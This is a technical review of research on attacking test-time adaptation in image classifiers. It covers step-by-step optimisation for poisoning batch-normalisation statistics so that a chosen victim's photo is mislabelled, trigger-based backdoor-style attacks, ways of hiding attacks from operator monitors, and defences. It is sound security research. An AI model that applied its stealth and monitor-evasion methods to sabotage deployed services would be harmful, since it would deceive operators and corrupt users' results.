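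Group normalisation with a single group is the same as layer normalisation, and with one channel per group it is the same as instance normalisation. In all three methods μ and σ depend only on the image being normalised, so the derivative of the victim's output with respect to a malicious value is exactly zero. These layers also need no stored statistics. *PSDNorm* (2025) notes that instance normalisation works the same way at test time as in training. Since a foggy photograph's own mean and standard deviation reflect the fog, instance normalisation may also correct part of a distribution shift without using any other photograph.

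*Group Normalization* (2018) proposes group normalisation as a way to avoid the problems BN has with small batches. It mentions in passing that BN uses stored statistics because normalising over a batch "is not legitimate at inference time". TeBN later dropped this restriction and normalised over the test batch.

Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which they apply to each token (a patch of the image, in a vision transformer) separately, so they have no batch statistics for an attacker to distort. Convolutional networks with group normalisation have none either, so the kind of normalisation layer matters here rather than the overall architecture. An operator who already has a BN network can't simply swap the layers, because the network learned its weights with BN in place. They would have to train or find another model, and would lose the accuracy that TeBN adds.

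*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that, even without an attack, networks with group or layer normalisation adapted more stably and failed less often than those with batch normalisation (BN). It tested three conditions that are common in practice: batches that mix several kinds of shift, very small batches and an uneven mix of labels. An ordinary batch of mixed images can distort BN statistics by the same mechanism as an attacker's batch, though without steering the result towards a chosen label.

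If a transformer has no BN layers and its parameters stay fixed, malicious inputs cannot distort how it normalises other inputs. They can if it adapts with TENT, which updates shared scale and shift parameters using the whole batch. *Adapt in the Wild* reports that some test images, even from ordinary users, produce large gradients that can damage the model. Wu and colleagues note that their attack has to work through the parameter update when a model has no BN layers.

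## Crafting inputs that flip one chosen prediction

To get one particular photograph mislabelled, an attacker needs images that shift the batch statistics in the right direction in thousands of channels at once. An attacker with a copy of the model can find such images by gradient descent, and Wu and colleagues' DIA uses this approach.

### One optimisation inside another

The model stays fixed while an attacker searches for an ordinary adversarial example. In DIA, the model changes along with the images, because it adapts to whichever ones the attacker tries. Wu and colleagues therefore write the attack as a two-level optimisation problem.

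Let B = M ∪ R be the batch, where M holds the malicious images and R everyone else's. The model's numbers fall into three groups: the batch statistics S(B), the scales and shifts A that the adaptation method updates (the γ and β of the BN layers), and all the other parameters F, which never change. For a victim's photograph x and a chosen wrong label t, the attacker solves

minimise over M: ℓ(f(x; A*, S(B), F), t)

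where A* = the A that minimises L(B; A, S(B), F)

The lower line is the operator's problem. L is the loss of the adaptation method, such as the entropy of the predictions in TENT, and the service minimises it in good faith. The upper line is the attacker's problem. Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, which for one image is −log of the probability that the adapted model gives to t. A probability of 0.01 makes the loss 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 makes it 0.69. (Wu and colleagues reuse the same framework to raise everyone's error rate, with a different ℓ.)

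Most adaptation methods take a single gradient step per batch, which doesn't come close to minimising L, so A* is A − η · ∂L/∂A. An attacker who knows the method and its step size η can compute this step exactly after each change to a pixel, instead of solving the lower problem in full.

### The algorithm

The attacker starts with some images of their own, a copy of the current model and a copy of the other inputs in the batch. DIA then repeats the following loop 500 times.

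1. Assemble the batch. Add the current perturbation δ to the malicious images and put them together with the benign ones.
2. Run the batch through the model and recompute the mean and variance at each BN layer in turn.
3. Optionally, compute the adaptation loss L and take one step on γ and β, as the service would.
4. Put the new statistics, the scales and shifts, and the fixed parameters together into one adapted model.
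5. Compute the loss ℓ on the victim's photograph and its gradient with respect to every pixel of the malicious images. Move each pixel by α = 1/255 in the direction that lowers the loss: δ ← δ − α · sign(∇ℓ).
6. Project the result back to a valid image, by clipping any pixel value below 0 or above 1.

Only the victim's loss drives the search, and the gradient in step 5 reaches the malicious pixels through the batch statistics.

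Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, each step moves every pixel by one brightness level of an 8-bit image, however small its gradient. Over five hundred steps, a pixel can go from black to white and most of the way back. In the main experiments, the projection only keeps the pixel values valid. If the attacker also wants the images to look normal, the projection clips δ to a perturbation budget as well.

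Wu and colleagues describe no early stopping, so the search can continue after the label flips and make the model more confident in the wrong answer. This probably helps in practice, because a high-confidence error is more likely to persist if the real service differs from the attacker's simulation. Wu and colleagues add that more steps, or several random starting points, could strengthen the attack.

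They also replaced this search with an attack that Chen and colleagues designed for adapting models. It optimises against an ensemble of models, three in this test. Success rates on the two CIFAR benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points.

### Leaving out the parameter update

Step 3 takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to differentiate through a gradient step, which involves second derivatives, to learn how a malicious pixel affects the victim through the update. Wu and colleagues warn that the resulting gradients can also be inconsistent. In most of their experiments, they leave the update out of the attacker's simulation and treat γ and β as unchanged by adaptation, although the service still updates them. The attacker then solves a single-level optimization problem, in which the malicious images affect the victim only through the batch statistics.

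The approximation is plausible because the service replaces the statistics completely for each batch but changes γ and β by only one small step.

To check it, Wu and colleagues ran both versions against the five methods that update parameters, on three benchmarks and with three numbers of malicious images. In 34 of the 45 comparisons the success rates differed by no more than one point, and the largest difference was 2.5 points. The full version took about ten times as long to compute and wasn't reliably better. On CIFAR-10-C it did slightly worse in 13 of 15 comparisons. Modelling the update perfectly should not weaken the attack, so the lower rates presumably come from the poor gradients or from chance, which can easily shift a rate measured over 750 batches by a point or two.

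Leaving out the update also means the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses. If the service predicts before it updates, as TENT does by default, this shortcut is exact. Nguyen and Nguyen leave out the update too. They compute their attack loss with only the source model's parameters and the batch statistics, and their images still work against five methods that update γ and β.

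For models without BN layers the shortcut fails, and the simulation has to include step 3.

### Success rates on the three benchmarks

Wu and colleagues treated every batch of 200 images as a separate attempt, with one victim and one wrong label picked at random. This gave 750 attempts on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C, spread evenly over the 15 corruptions at severity 3. They used a ResNet-26 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. The attacker used the shortcut and could set the malicious pixels to any valid value. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, and its last four columns show the four kinds of pseudo-labelling.

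| Benchmark | Malicious images | TeBN | TENT | Hard | Soft | Robust | Conjugate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.9 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 23.2 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 55.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.8 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 46.8 | 26.4 | 31.2 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 93.7 | 72.8 | 87.3 | 78.5 | 82.9 | 71.6 |
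| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.8 | 75.7 | 69.9 | 62.7 | 66.4 | 57.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.5 | 98.7 | 96.5 | 94.1 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

An attacker who controls 5% of the batch almost always flips the chosen prediction on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, the same share fails about three times in four, and the attacker needs 20% of the batch to succeed 83 to 93% of the time.

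Even the low figures are far above chance. Without an attack, TeBN misclassifies about 11% of CIFAR-10-C images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would predict a randomly chosen wrong label about once in 80 attempts. Ten malicious images raise that rate to one in four.

High success rates, such as 99.5%, overstate how many victims lost a correct answer. Wu and colleagues picked the victims at random, and the model would have misclassified nearly half of the ImageNet-C photographs anyway. For those victims, the attack replaced one wrong answer with another, which is still a large gain for an attacker who wants a specific wrong label.

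TeBN is usually the easiest method to attack, as one would expect when the malicious images target only the statistics. Updating γ and β, which the attacker's simulation ignores, lowers the attack's success rate by up to 6.7 points on ImageNet-C with ten malicious images and up to 22 points on CIFAR-100-C with twenty. Using more malicious images offsets this drop.

### Why CIFAR-10-C is harder to attack

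The attacker needs about 64 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 16 on ImageNet-C for near-certain success against TeBN. Wu and colleagues report this difference but don't explain it, and none of their experiments isolates a cause.

CIFAR-100-C needs only half as many malicious images as CIFAR-10-C. Neither image size nor depth can explain this, because the images are the same size and Wu and colleagues attacked the same architecture on both. The two benchmarks differ in the number of classes and, with it, in how well the model does. The error rate without an attack is about 11% on CIFAR-10-C, 35% on CIFAR-100-C and 48% on ImageNet-C, so across the three benchmarks, attacks get easier as the error rate rises. The severity experiments fit this pattern, and a model whose top classes are close together could explain both.

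It is unclear whether the number of classes itself is the cause. *FedPoisonTTP*, which measures damage to overall accuracy rather than to one victim, also finds more harm on CIFAR-100-C and attributes this to the greater difficulty and sensitivity of a benchmark with more classes. But extra classes also give the chosen wrong label more competitors to beat, so the effect on a targeted attack could go either way. Nguyen and Nguyen's results are mixed. With a wave pattern as the trigger, their attack succeeded more often on CIFAR-10-C than on CIFAR-100-C. With a small patch, it succeeded less often on CIFAR-10-C, averaging 84% over five adaptation methods, compared with 91% on CIFAR-100-C.

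ImageNet-C differs from the CIFAR benchmarks in image size, class count and network, and the network alone can matter a lot. On CIFAR-100-C with 20 malicious images and TeBN, the attack succeeded in 94% of batches against the ResNet-26, 72% against a VGG-19 and 65% against a Wide ResNet-28. This 29-point spread is about as large as many of the differences between benchmarks. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs would test the effect of image size, and keeping only 10 or 100 classes would test the effect of class count, but Wu and colleagues did neither.

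### Changing the model, the batch and the adaptation method

The choice of architecture matters less as the attacker's share grows. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-100-C, the attack on TeBN succeeded at least 88% of the time against all three networks. The Wide ResNet was the hardest of the three to attack with 10 images, but the success rate against it rose from 30% with 10 images to 97% with 40.

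Wu and colleagues tried two methods of training on heavily altered images, AugMix and DeepAugment, on ImageNet-C, and both gave mild protection. With ten malicious images, the attack's lowest success rate across the six adaptation methods was 93% against the standard model and 87% against the models trained with AugMix or DeepAugment. With twenty, the attack always succeeded against all the models.

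Smaller batches do not protect the model much either. Wu and colleagues kept the malicious share at 10% and varied the batch size from 200 down to 10, where the attacker has one image. Against TeBN, that one image succeeded 61% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, 75% on CIFAR-100-C and every time on ImageNet-C. The attack was clearly less successful than with a batch of 200 only on CIFAR-100-C, where the larger batch gave a 94% success rate.

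A stronger parameter update makes the attack more effective. Wu and colleagues raised the adaptation step size from 0.001 to 0.005 and, in a separate test, let the model take five steps on each batch. The table shows the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C with ten malicious images.

| Adaptation method | Default update | Step size five times larger | Five steps per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 98.7% | 87.7% | 93.6% |
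| Hard pseudo-labels | 96.5% | 83.7% | 88.5% |
| Soft pseudo-labels | 94.1% | 74.7% | 79.7% |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 96.0% | 82.1% | 87.2% |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 92.8% | 71.5% | 77.9% |

The lower success rate is weak evidence that a larger step size works as a defence, because the attacker in these tests still used the shortcut. The shortcut assumes that the update barely changes anything, and that assumption gets worse as the update gets stronger. An attacker who put step 3 back into the loop might recover some or all of the lost success rate, but Wu and colleagues don't report that test. They do warn that, because the shortcut attacks only the statistics, testing a defence on a method that also updates parameters could give a false sense of robustness. The larger step size also lowers accuracy for ordinary users by about 4 points, and with 20 malicious images the attack succeeded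 at least 98% of the time in every case.

ETA refines TENT by updating the model only on inputs whose predictions look reliable. It still computes its statistics from the whole batch, so DIA applies without modification. On the CIFAR benchmarks, ETA was easier to attack than TENT. With 20 malicious images, the success rate was 53% for ETA and 46% for TENT on CIFAR-10-C, and 87% and 73% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, ETA was harder to attack. The success rate was 41% for ETA and 76% for TENT with five malicious images, and 82% and 99% with ten. With 20, the attack on ETA succeeded 99% of the time.

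DENT, which defends against adversarial examples by adapting to its inputs, also protects other people's images only slightly. On ImageNet-C with an ordinary ResNet-50, the attack succeeded in 78% of batches containing 20 malicious images and 98% of those containing 40.

### What the attacker gains from inside knowledge

All the success rates above are for an attacker who always knew the model's current parameters and could see the other inputs in the batch. Every method except TeBN changes the parameters as it adapts. In the experiments, γ and β carried over from one batch to the next, so each attack began from a slightly different model, which earlier attacks had helped to shape.

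Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who can't see the other inputs. The attacker replaces the missing images with random images from the training set, adds noise similar to that on the victim's photograph, and draws a new random selection at each step of the search. In a harder version, the attacker also doesn't know which batch the victim's photograph will be in, so they make all their malicious images identical and spread them through the whole stream. The victim's batch then contains the intended number on average. If that average is 10 in a batch of 200, the actual number will usually be between 7 and 13.

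The table gives success rates on the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise.

| Malicious images | What the attacker knows | TeBN | TENT | Hard pseudo-labels | Conjugate pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The whole batch | 92% | 92% | 72% | 52% |
| 5 | Not the other inputs | 64% | 52% | 44% | 28% |
| 5 | Neither the other inputs nor the victim's batch | 60% | 44% | 40% | 28% |
| 10 | The whole batch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
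| 10 | Not the other inputs | 100% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | Neither the other inputs nor the victim's batch | 100% | 92% | 84% | 80% |

With five malicious images, the attacker lost between a quarter and half of their successes, and with ten they lost a much smaller share. With twenty, every attack succeeded under all three conditions.

Stand-ins probably work so well because the attacker needs only the other images' effect on the averages, not the images themselves. The mean of a channel over 190 images with the same kind of noise typically varies by only about 0.07 standard deviations from one random selection to another. But with few malicious images the attack has little margin, and an error of that size in many channels at once can make the attack fail.

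These results are encouraging for an attacker, but the test conditions were favorable. Gaussian noise is easier to attack than the average corruption (with five malicious images and TeBN, the success rate is 92% against 81%), and ImageNet-C is the easiest benchmark to attack. Each figure also comes from only 25 batches, so 64% means 16 successes. The test doesn't show how well the attack would work on CIFAR-10-C, where even an attacker with full knowledge succeeds only 26% of the time with ten malicious images.

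The attacker still knows the victim's photograph, the kind of noise on it and the current parameters, which an outsider often would not. The attacker also gains access to the training images, which Wu and colleagues exclude from their threat model. That access is probably a minor advantage, since public photographs of similar things might work as well.

Wu and colleagues leave attackers who do not know the model's parameters to future work. This hardly matters for TeBN, because anyone with the source model has everything the attack needs. For the other methods, the closest evidence comes from Nguyen and Nguyen. Their attacker has only the source model and sees nobody else's inputs, yet succeeds about 90% of the time. The attacker repeatedly splits their own images at random into pretend victims, pretend bystanders and malicious images, and optimises the malicious ones to work across all the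 splits.

That figure isn't comparable with Wu and colleagues', though, because the victims' images carry the attacker's trigger. Su and colleagues compared existing attacks under assumptions they consider realistic and concluded that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed".

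## Hiding the attack from the operator

An operator can look for signs of an attack in the images users submit and in the predictions the model returns. A careful attacker therefore has to make malicious images look normal and avoid shifting the predictions on other people's images in ways that stand out even when nobody knows the right answers.

### Malicious images that look ordinary

Wu and colleagues note that a model may reject anomalous inputs or refuse to adapt to them, so they also tested DIA on images that had to look normal.

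DIA still works when the changes to the images are small enough to fool a human inspector, but the attacker has to supply more of the batch. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, each pixel changes by at most about 3% of its range, and the altered photographs look almost identical to the originals. Near-certain success on ImageNet-C then takes 32 malicious images out of 200, about twice as many as without a limit. With a budget of 32/255, an attack with five malicious images did about as well as the unlimited version.

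Wu and colleagues also used bad weather as camouflage. They took clean photographs and added artificial snowflakes, which are small patches that cover parts of the picture at random places. They then adjusted the flakes' intensity and direction with the same gradient that DIA normally applies to pixels, and put the results into batches of ImageNet-C images with the snow corruption. They did the same with artificial fog. With 20 malicious images out of 200, the attack succeeded in 60% to 68% of the snow batches and 72% to 84% of the fog batches, depending on the adaptation method. Twenty unlimited images succeed every time, so the disguise has a real cost. (Each figure probably rests on 25 batches, too few to rank the methods.)

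An operator can't remove the poisoned images by filtering out snow, because every image in the batch has snow on it. Nguyen and Nguyen add that malicious changes can resemble the natural corruptions that adaptation is meant to handle, and that nobody can inspect a high-volume stream by hand.

Images that look normal to a person may still produce unusual features inside the network. Park and colleagues found that malicious images became clear outliers in the deeper layers. Su and colleagues add a penalty that keeps each malicious image's features close to those of the photograph it started from, comparing their means and covariances before each normalisation layer. The penalty is meant to make the attack carry over to other users' images, but it should also help the attack evade a detector that looks for outliers.

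This disguise doesn't suit every attack. A malicious image with the same mean and variance in every channel as an ordinary one would leave the batch statistics unchanged, so it couldn't affect anyone through them. Su and colleagues can still use the disguise because they mainly target the parameter update. An attacker who relies on the batch statistics has to spread the shift over more images, so that each one deviates less.

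### Keeping the other predictions correct

Forty malicious images in a batch of 200 can spoil other users' predictions as well as the victim's. Wu and colleagues' stealthy version of DIA adds a term to the attacker's loss to prevent this:

minimise over M: ℓ(f(x; θ*(M ∪ R)), t) + ω · ℓ(f(R′; θ*(M ∪ R)), y′)

Here R′ is the set of benign inputs other than the victim x, with true labels y′. The first term pushes the victim towards the wrong label t, and the second keeps the predictions for R′ correct. The weight ω sets how much the second term counts. With ω = 0, this is the ordinary targeted attack.

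Wu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images and TeBN. At ω = 0.1, accuracy on the other benign inputs fell by only about 2 points, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time, compared with 93% for the ordinary attack. The success rate fell much more for a Wide ResNet-28 than for a ResNet-26 or a VGG-19.

The second term uses the true labels of other people's images, which an attacker is unlikely to have. The attacker doesn't really need them to hide the attack, because the operator has no labels either and can only notice that predictions have changed. An attacker who can see the batch could run it through the model without the malicious images, record the predictions and use those in place of y′.

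### Why flipping a whole class stands out

An attacker who can't see the victim's photograph can't tune the malicious images to it. They can target a whole category instead, for example by making the model classify every stop sign as a "go" sign, but this changes the model's output for everyone who submits a stop sign.

Suppose a service sorts images into ten equally common classes, so each label gets about 20 predictions in a batch of 200. If an attack makes the model label every class A image as B, the count for A drops to zero and the count for B rises to about 40. An operator who tracks the counts would notice, because a label's count typically varies by only about 4 from batch to batch by chance. With 1,000 classes, a batch of 200 usually contains no image of a given class, so the surge would show only over many batches.

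Attackers can also cause a surge in predictions of one class by accident. Su and colleagues found that simply maximizing the loss on malicious images tends to push them all toward whichever wrong class the model already finds most likely. A model that updates itself on these images soon favors that class and can collapse into predicting it. Some adaptation methods also give less weight to inputs from over-represented classes, which weakens the attack. Su and colleagues therefore assign each true class a different wrong class, so that the errors spread over all the labels.

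Nguyen and Nguyen's May 2026 attack aims to make the model assign the label t to any image that carries a trigger, whatever the image shows, and classify all other images as usual. They call this attack sample-wise and earlier ones, including DIA, class-wise. "Class-wise" doesn't fit DIA well, since Wu and colleagues attacked one photograph at a time. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack is new because it lets the attacker pick out individual victims without seeing their images.

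The trigger can be a sticker on an object or a marker in content that the attacker provides and the victim's application passes on. Nguyen and Nguyen mainly tested a faint wave over the whole image and a patch in the image's four corners. They also tested a slight warping of the image that people can't easily see, and its success rate ranged from 81% to nearly 100% across five adaptation methods.

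### Rehearsing with the attacker's own images

The attacker prepares the malicious images on a private copy of the source model, in practice batches made entirely of their own images. In each of 500 rounds, they divide the images at random into three groups:

- Victim images, 5% to 20% of the batch, receive the trigger.
- Support images, 40% to 60%, carry the perturbations that the attacker is optimising.
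- Benign images make up the rest. They stay unaltered and stand in for other users' images.

Over many rounds, every image serves as a support image, so each ends up with its own perturbation. Because the groups keep changing, a perturbation can't depend on one particular victim or set of neighbors. When the attack begins, the attacker submits all the perturbed images, and real users supply the victims and the benign images.

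Each round uses two losses. The attack loss is the cross-entropy between the predictions on the triggered images and the label t. The stealth loss compares the predictions on the benign images in two versions of the batch, one without the trigger and perturbations and one with them. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / Q(c))

where P(c) and Q(c) are the probabilities that the two versions give to class c. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. No true labels appear in it, because the attacker only wants the predictions to stay as they were.

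### Success against stealth

The two losses almost always conflict. Nguyen and Nguyen measured the cosine between the losses' gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways, and found it negative in 99.9% of the optimisation steps. One would expect this from an attack through shared statistics. To move the triggered images towards t, the perturbations have to shift the means and variances of the batch. The same shifts alter the predictions on the benign images, while the stealth loss is lowest when nothing shifts.

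Adding the two losses together gives an attack that is well hidden but usually fails. Standard methods for combining conflicting goals do little better because they treat both goals as equally important. Even a well-hidden attack is useless to the attacker if it fails, so Nguyen and Nguyen prioritize success over stealth.

The update starts from the attack gradient and can differ from it by at most half the gradient's length. Within that limit, it takes the direction with the best worst-case improvement over all weighted mixes of the two losses. Moving towards the stealth gradient reaches the limit sooner when the two gradients disagree more. A small enough step in the chosen direction always lowers the attack loss if the perturbations stay within their budget. The attacker clips any update that exceeds the budget, and a clipped update may not lower the attack loss. In practice, about 3%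 of the updates failed to lower it, and discarding those changed the success rate by less than half a point.

The table compares ways of combining the losses. The results are for CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, averaged over the adaptation methods. Entropy drift is the Wasserstein distance between the entropies of the model's predictions with and without the attack. Augmentation inconsistency measures how much the attack changes the rate at which the model gives different labels to an image and an altered copy of it. Both metrics use only images without the trigger, and lower values mean the attack is better hidden.

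| How the attacker combines the losses | Success rate | Entropy drift | Augmentation inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss only | 87.4% | 0.245 | 20.1 |
| Sum of both losses | 37.7% | 0.078 | 5.8 |
| PCGrad (standard method) | 38.6% | 0.153 | 10.2 |
| CAGrad (standard method) | 48.7% | 0.165 | 11.0 |
| Same limit in every direction | 79.9% | 0.218 | 16.6 |
| Success first | 91.0% | 0.225 | 20.2 |

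By these two measures, putting success first hides the attack hardly any better than ignoring stealth. This is partly because, on the CIFAR benchmarks, the update can move towards the stealth gradient by at most about 15% of the attack gradient's length whenever the gradients conflict. The benefit appears instead in the mix of predicted labels. Nguyen and Nguyen report that the attack loss alone produces clear spikes in some labels, while their full method stays close to the normal mix.

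### How well the trigger attack works

Nguyen and Nguyen compared their attack with two earlier ones, RTTDP (Su and colleagues) and FCA (Rifat and colleagues). The original versions of both almost always failed to get triggered images classified as t, because they don't use the trigger. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore used both attacks' losses in their own rehearsal procedure. The table gives the success rates averaged over five adaptation methods.

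| Benchmark | Trigger | No attack | RTTDP, adapted | FCA, adapted | Sample-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Wave | 3% | 28% | 57% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Patch | 3% | 41% | 54% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Wave | 0.1% | 36% | 49% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Patch | 0.9% | 73% | 76% | 91% |
| ImageNet-C | Wave | 0.04% | 47% | 91% | 96% |
| ImageNet-C | Patch | 0.1% | 28% | 79% | 91% |

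The trigger has almost no effect without the malicious images, as the "no attack" column shows. Much of the success seems to come from the rehearsal, which raised FCA from zero to 91% on ImageNet-C with the wave trigger.

FCA was also easier to spot than the sample-wise attack. Its entropy drift was about 0.6 on all three benchmarks, against 0.16 to 0.24 for the sample-wise attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the KL divergence between the label distributions with and without the attack was more than 0.03 for FCA and 0.006 for the sample-wise attack. RTTDP disturbed entropy and augmentation consistency the least, but it was also the least successful attack.

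These comparisons show that the attack is less conspicuous than FCA, but not that it would escape detection. Nguyen and Nguyen did not run a detector with an alarm threshold or measure how much the same quantities vary on ordinary days. A drift of 0.23 isn't obviously negligible, since entropy falls by about that much when a two-class prediction goes from 75/25 to 90/10.

Their measures also leave out the predictions on the malicious images, which the operator can see too. Nguyen and Nguyen found that these predictions have even lower entropy than those on benign images, so filters that discard high-entropy inputs don't remove the malicious images. But an operator who looked for unusually confident predictions might notice them, particularly if the malicious images make up half the batch.

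### The attacker's share of the batch

The main results assume that the attacker supplies half of every batch, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. A single attacker would therefore have to send as many images as all other users combined. The attacker could split these images across many accounts, but few services would fail to notice that their traffic had doubled.

When Nguyen and Nguyen let the attacker's share vary at random between 10% and 50%, the average success rate fell to about 60%. When they drew the shares mostly from near 10%, it fell to about 38%. The adapted versions of FCA and RTTDP reached at most 14% under the same conditions. Smaller perturbation budgets also lowered the success rate. Nguyen and Nguyen list very low attacker shares as a limitation of their attack. DIA needs only 5% of the batch on ImageNet-C, but its attacker knows the victim's photograph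 and the model's current parameters. Attackers without that knowledge have so far needed a larger share.

The attack's success rate also generally rose with the number of victims (images carrying the trigger) when the batch size and the number of malicious images were fixed.

### Defences that Nguyen and Nguyen tried

Filtering by entropy did not help, and neither did most other defenses. The table gives results on CIFAR-10-C, with the attacker again controlling half the batch.

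| Defence | Trigger | Success rate without the defence | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBN, which uses medians in place of batch means | Wave | 92% | 80% |
| MedBN | Patch | 84% | 77% |
| Removing suspected triggers from the images | Patch | 84% | 56% |

The median has a zero derivative with respect to most of the values in the batch, so an attacker who optimises directly against MedBN gets little gradient information. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker instead optimises against the source model with ordinary BN, and the resulting images still succeed against MedBN.

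The most effective defence was CoTTA, an adaptation method that averages the model's parameters over time instead of using each update directly. It cut the attack's success rate to about 13%. When the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images, the rate rose to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen did not optimise the attack against the averaging, so a stronger attack may exceed 41%.

### What an operator can monitor without labels

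The simplest monitor counts how often the model predicts each label. It should catch an attack that flips a whole common class, but it is worse at detecting triggers. In the ten-class example, if 5% of the images carry the trigger and all of them receive the label t, the count for t rises from about 20 per batch to about 29, which is roughly twice the normal variation. One such batch is weak evidence of an attack, but ten in a row would be strong evidence if the true mix of images were stable. The true mix often changes, though, and the operator can't tell from the counts whether the rise comes from an attack or a real increase in one kind of image. If one image in a thousand carries the trigger, the rise is far too small to see.

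An operator can also track the entropy of the predictions or their consistency across altered copies of an image, as Nguyen and Nguyen did. But they could compare the same images with and without the attack, while an operator can only compare new batches with past ones, and the weather may have changed since then. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test monitors that look for trends over time or for unusual features inside the network.

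Other methods try to estimate the error rate itself. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's predictions with those it makes when dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. If the two often disagree, accuracy is probably low. Across six adaptation methods, its estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points more accurate than those of four earlier approaches.

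Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm with a statistical guarantee. It works like this:

1. Before deployment, the operator measures the source model's error on 1,000 labelled images from the original distribution and adds a margin for chance.
2. For each test batch, the monitor counts the predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Uncertainty here means 1 minus the highest class probability.
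3. From the average of these counts over the whole stream, the monitor subtracts the share of labelled images that were uncertain but correct. With another margin for chance, this gives a lower bound on the average error so far.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the original error by more than a tolerance, which was 5 points in most of the experiments.

After each update, the monitor recalculates the threshold by running the adapted model on the labelled images again. Otherwise a method like TENT, which steadily lowers uncertainty, would make the errors seem to disappear.

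Schirmer and colleagues capped the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20%. On ImageNet-C images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all the adaptation methods they tried. It also caught a TENT model that they had deliberately made collapse into predicting a single class by using a very large step size. The guarantee depends on uncertainty separating right answers from wrong ones about as well on the test data as on the original data. This condition held in nearly all their tests, but an operator would need labels to check it.

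An alarm like this could help against an attack that raises everyone's error rate, but it would miss most targeted attacks:

- Flipping one image in a batch of 200 adds at most half a point to the error rate. The stealthy version of DIA adds about 2 points for the other users, and a trigger on 5% of the images adds at most 5 points through its victims. All of these can stay within the tolerance.
- The monitor averages over the whole stream. If an attack adds 30 points to the error rate for 50 batches after 950 normal ones, the running average rises by only 1.5 points.
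- Operators turn on adaptation because they expect some loss of accuracy, and have to set the tolerance high enough to allow for it. In the collapse test, Schirmer and colleagues raised it to 20 points to ignore errors from the corruption itself. An attacker can hide inside that allowance.
- The guarantee limits false alarms and doesn't promise to detect every failure. Confident mistakes look like correct answers to this monitor, and targeted attacks are optimised to produce exactly such mistakes.

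Averages are unlikely to reveal a single wrong answer. The operator could instead classify each image twice, in batches with different neighbors, and treat a change of label as a warning. This would double the computation, and images near a decision boundary would sometimes change labels without any attack. The check might expose malicious images tuned to one particular batch, but it would do much less against an attacker who supplies half the traffic, since the second batch would be half malicious too.

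## Raising the error rate on every benign input in the batch

An attacker who simply wants a service to fail, such as a competitor, has no need to pick a victim. Wu and colleagues adapted DIA to this goal by changing only the loss. Let M be the malicious images, R everyone else's images and y the true labels of R. The attacker solves

maximise over M: ℓ(f(R; θ*(M ∪ R)), y)

The search runs as in the targeted attack, but each step changes the malicious pixels to raise the cross-entropy over all the benign images together. Any wrong label counts as a success. This is difficult because a single set of shifted means and variances has to cause errors on 160 or more images at once.

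The table gives results for TeBN at corruption severity 3, with batches of 200 and no limit on the malicious pixels. The last column is the added error divided by the attacker's share of the batch.

| Benchmark | Malicious images | Benign error, no attack | Benign error, attack | Added points per 1% of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 10.7% | 15.7% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 10.7% | 20.1% | 0.9 |
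| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 10.7% | 28.0% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 36.6% | 43.8% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 38.6% | 52.0% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 34.5% | 58.4% | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 48.0% | 57.4% | 3.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 48.0% | 67.2% | 3.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 47.8% | 79.0% | 3.1 |

(The CIFAR-100-C baselines look wrong. Wu and colleagues explain that the baseline varies with the number of malicious images, but leaving 10 or 20 more images out of each batch shouldn't move an average over more than 100,000 images by 4 points. If the true baseline is 34.5% throughout, the first two CIFAR-100-C rows understate the damage.)

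On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images cause about 56 extra errors among the other 180. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images cause about 28 extra errors among the other 160, which is less than one per malicious image.

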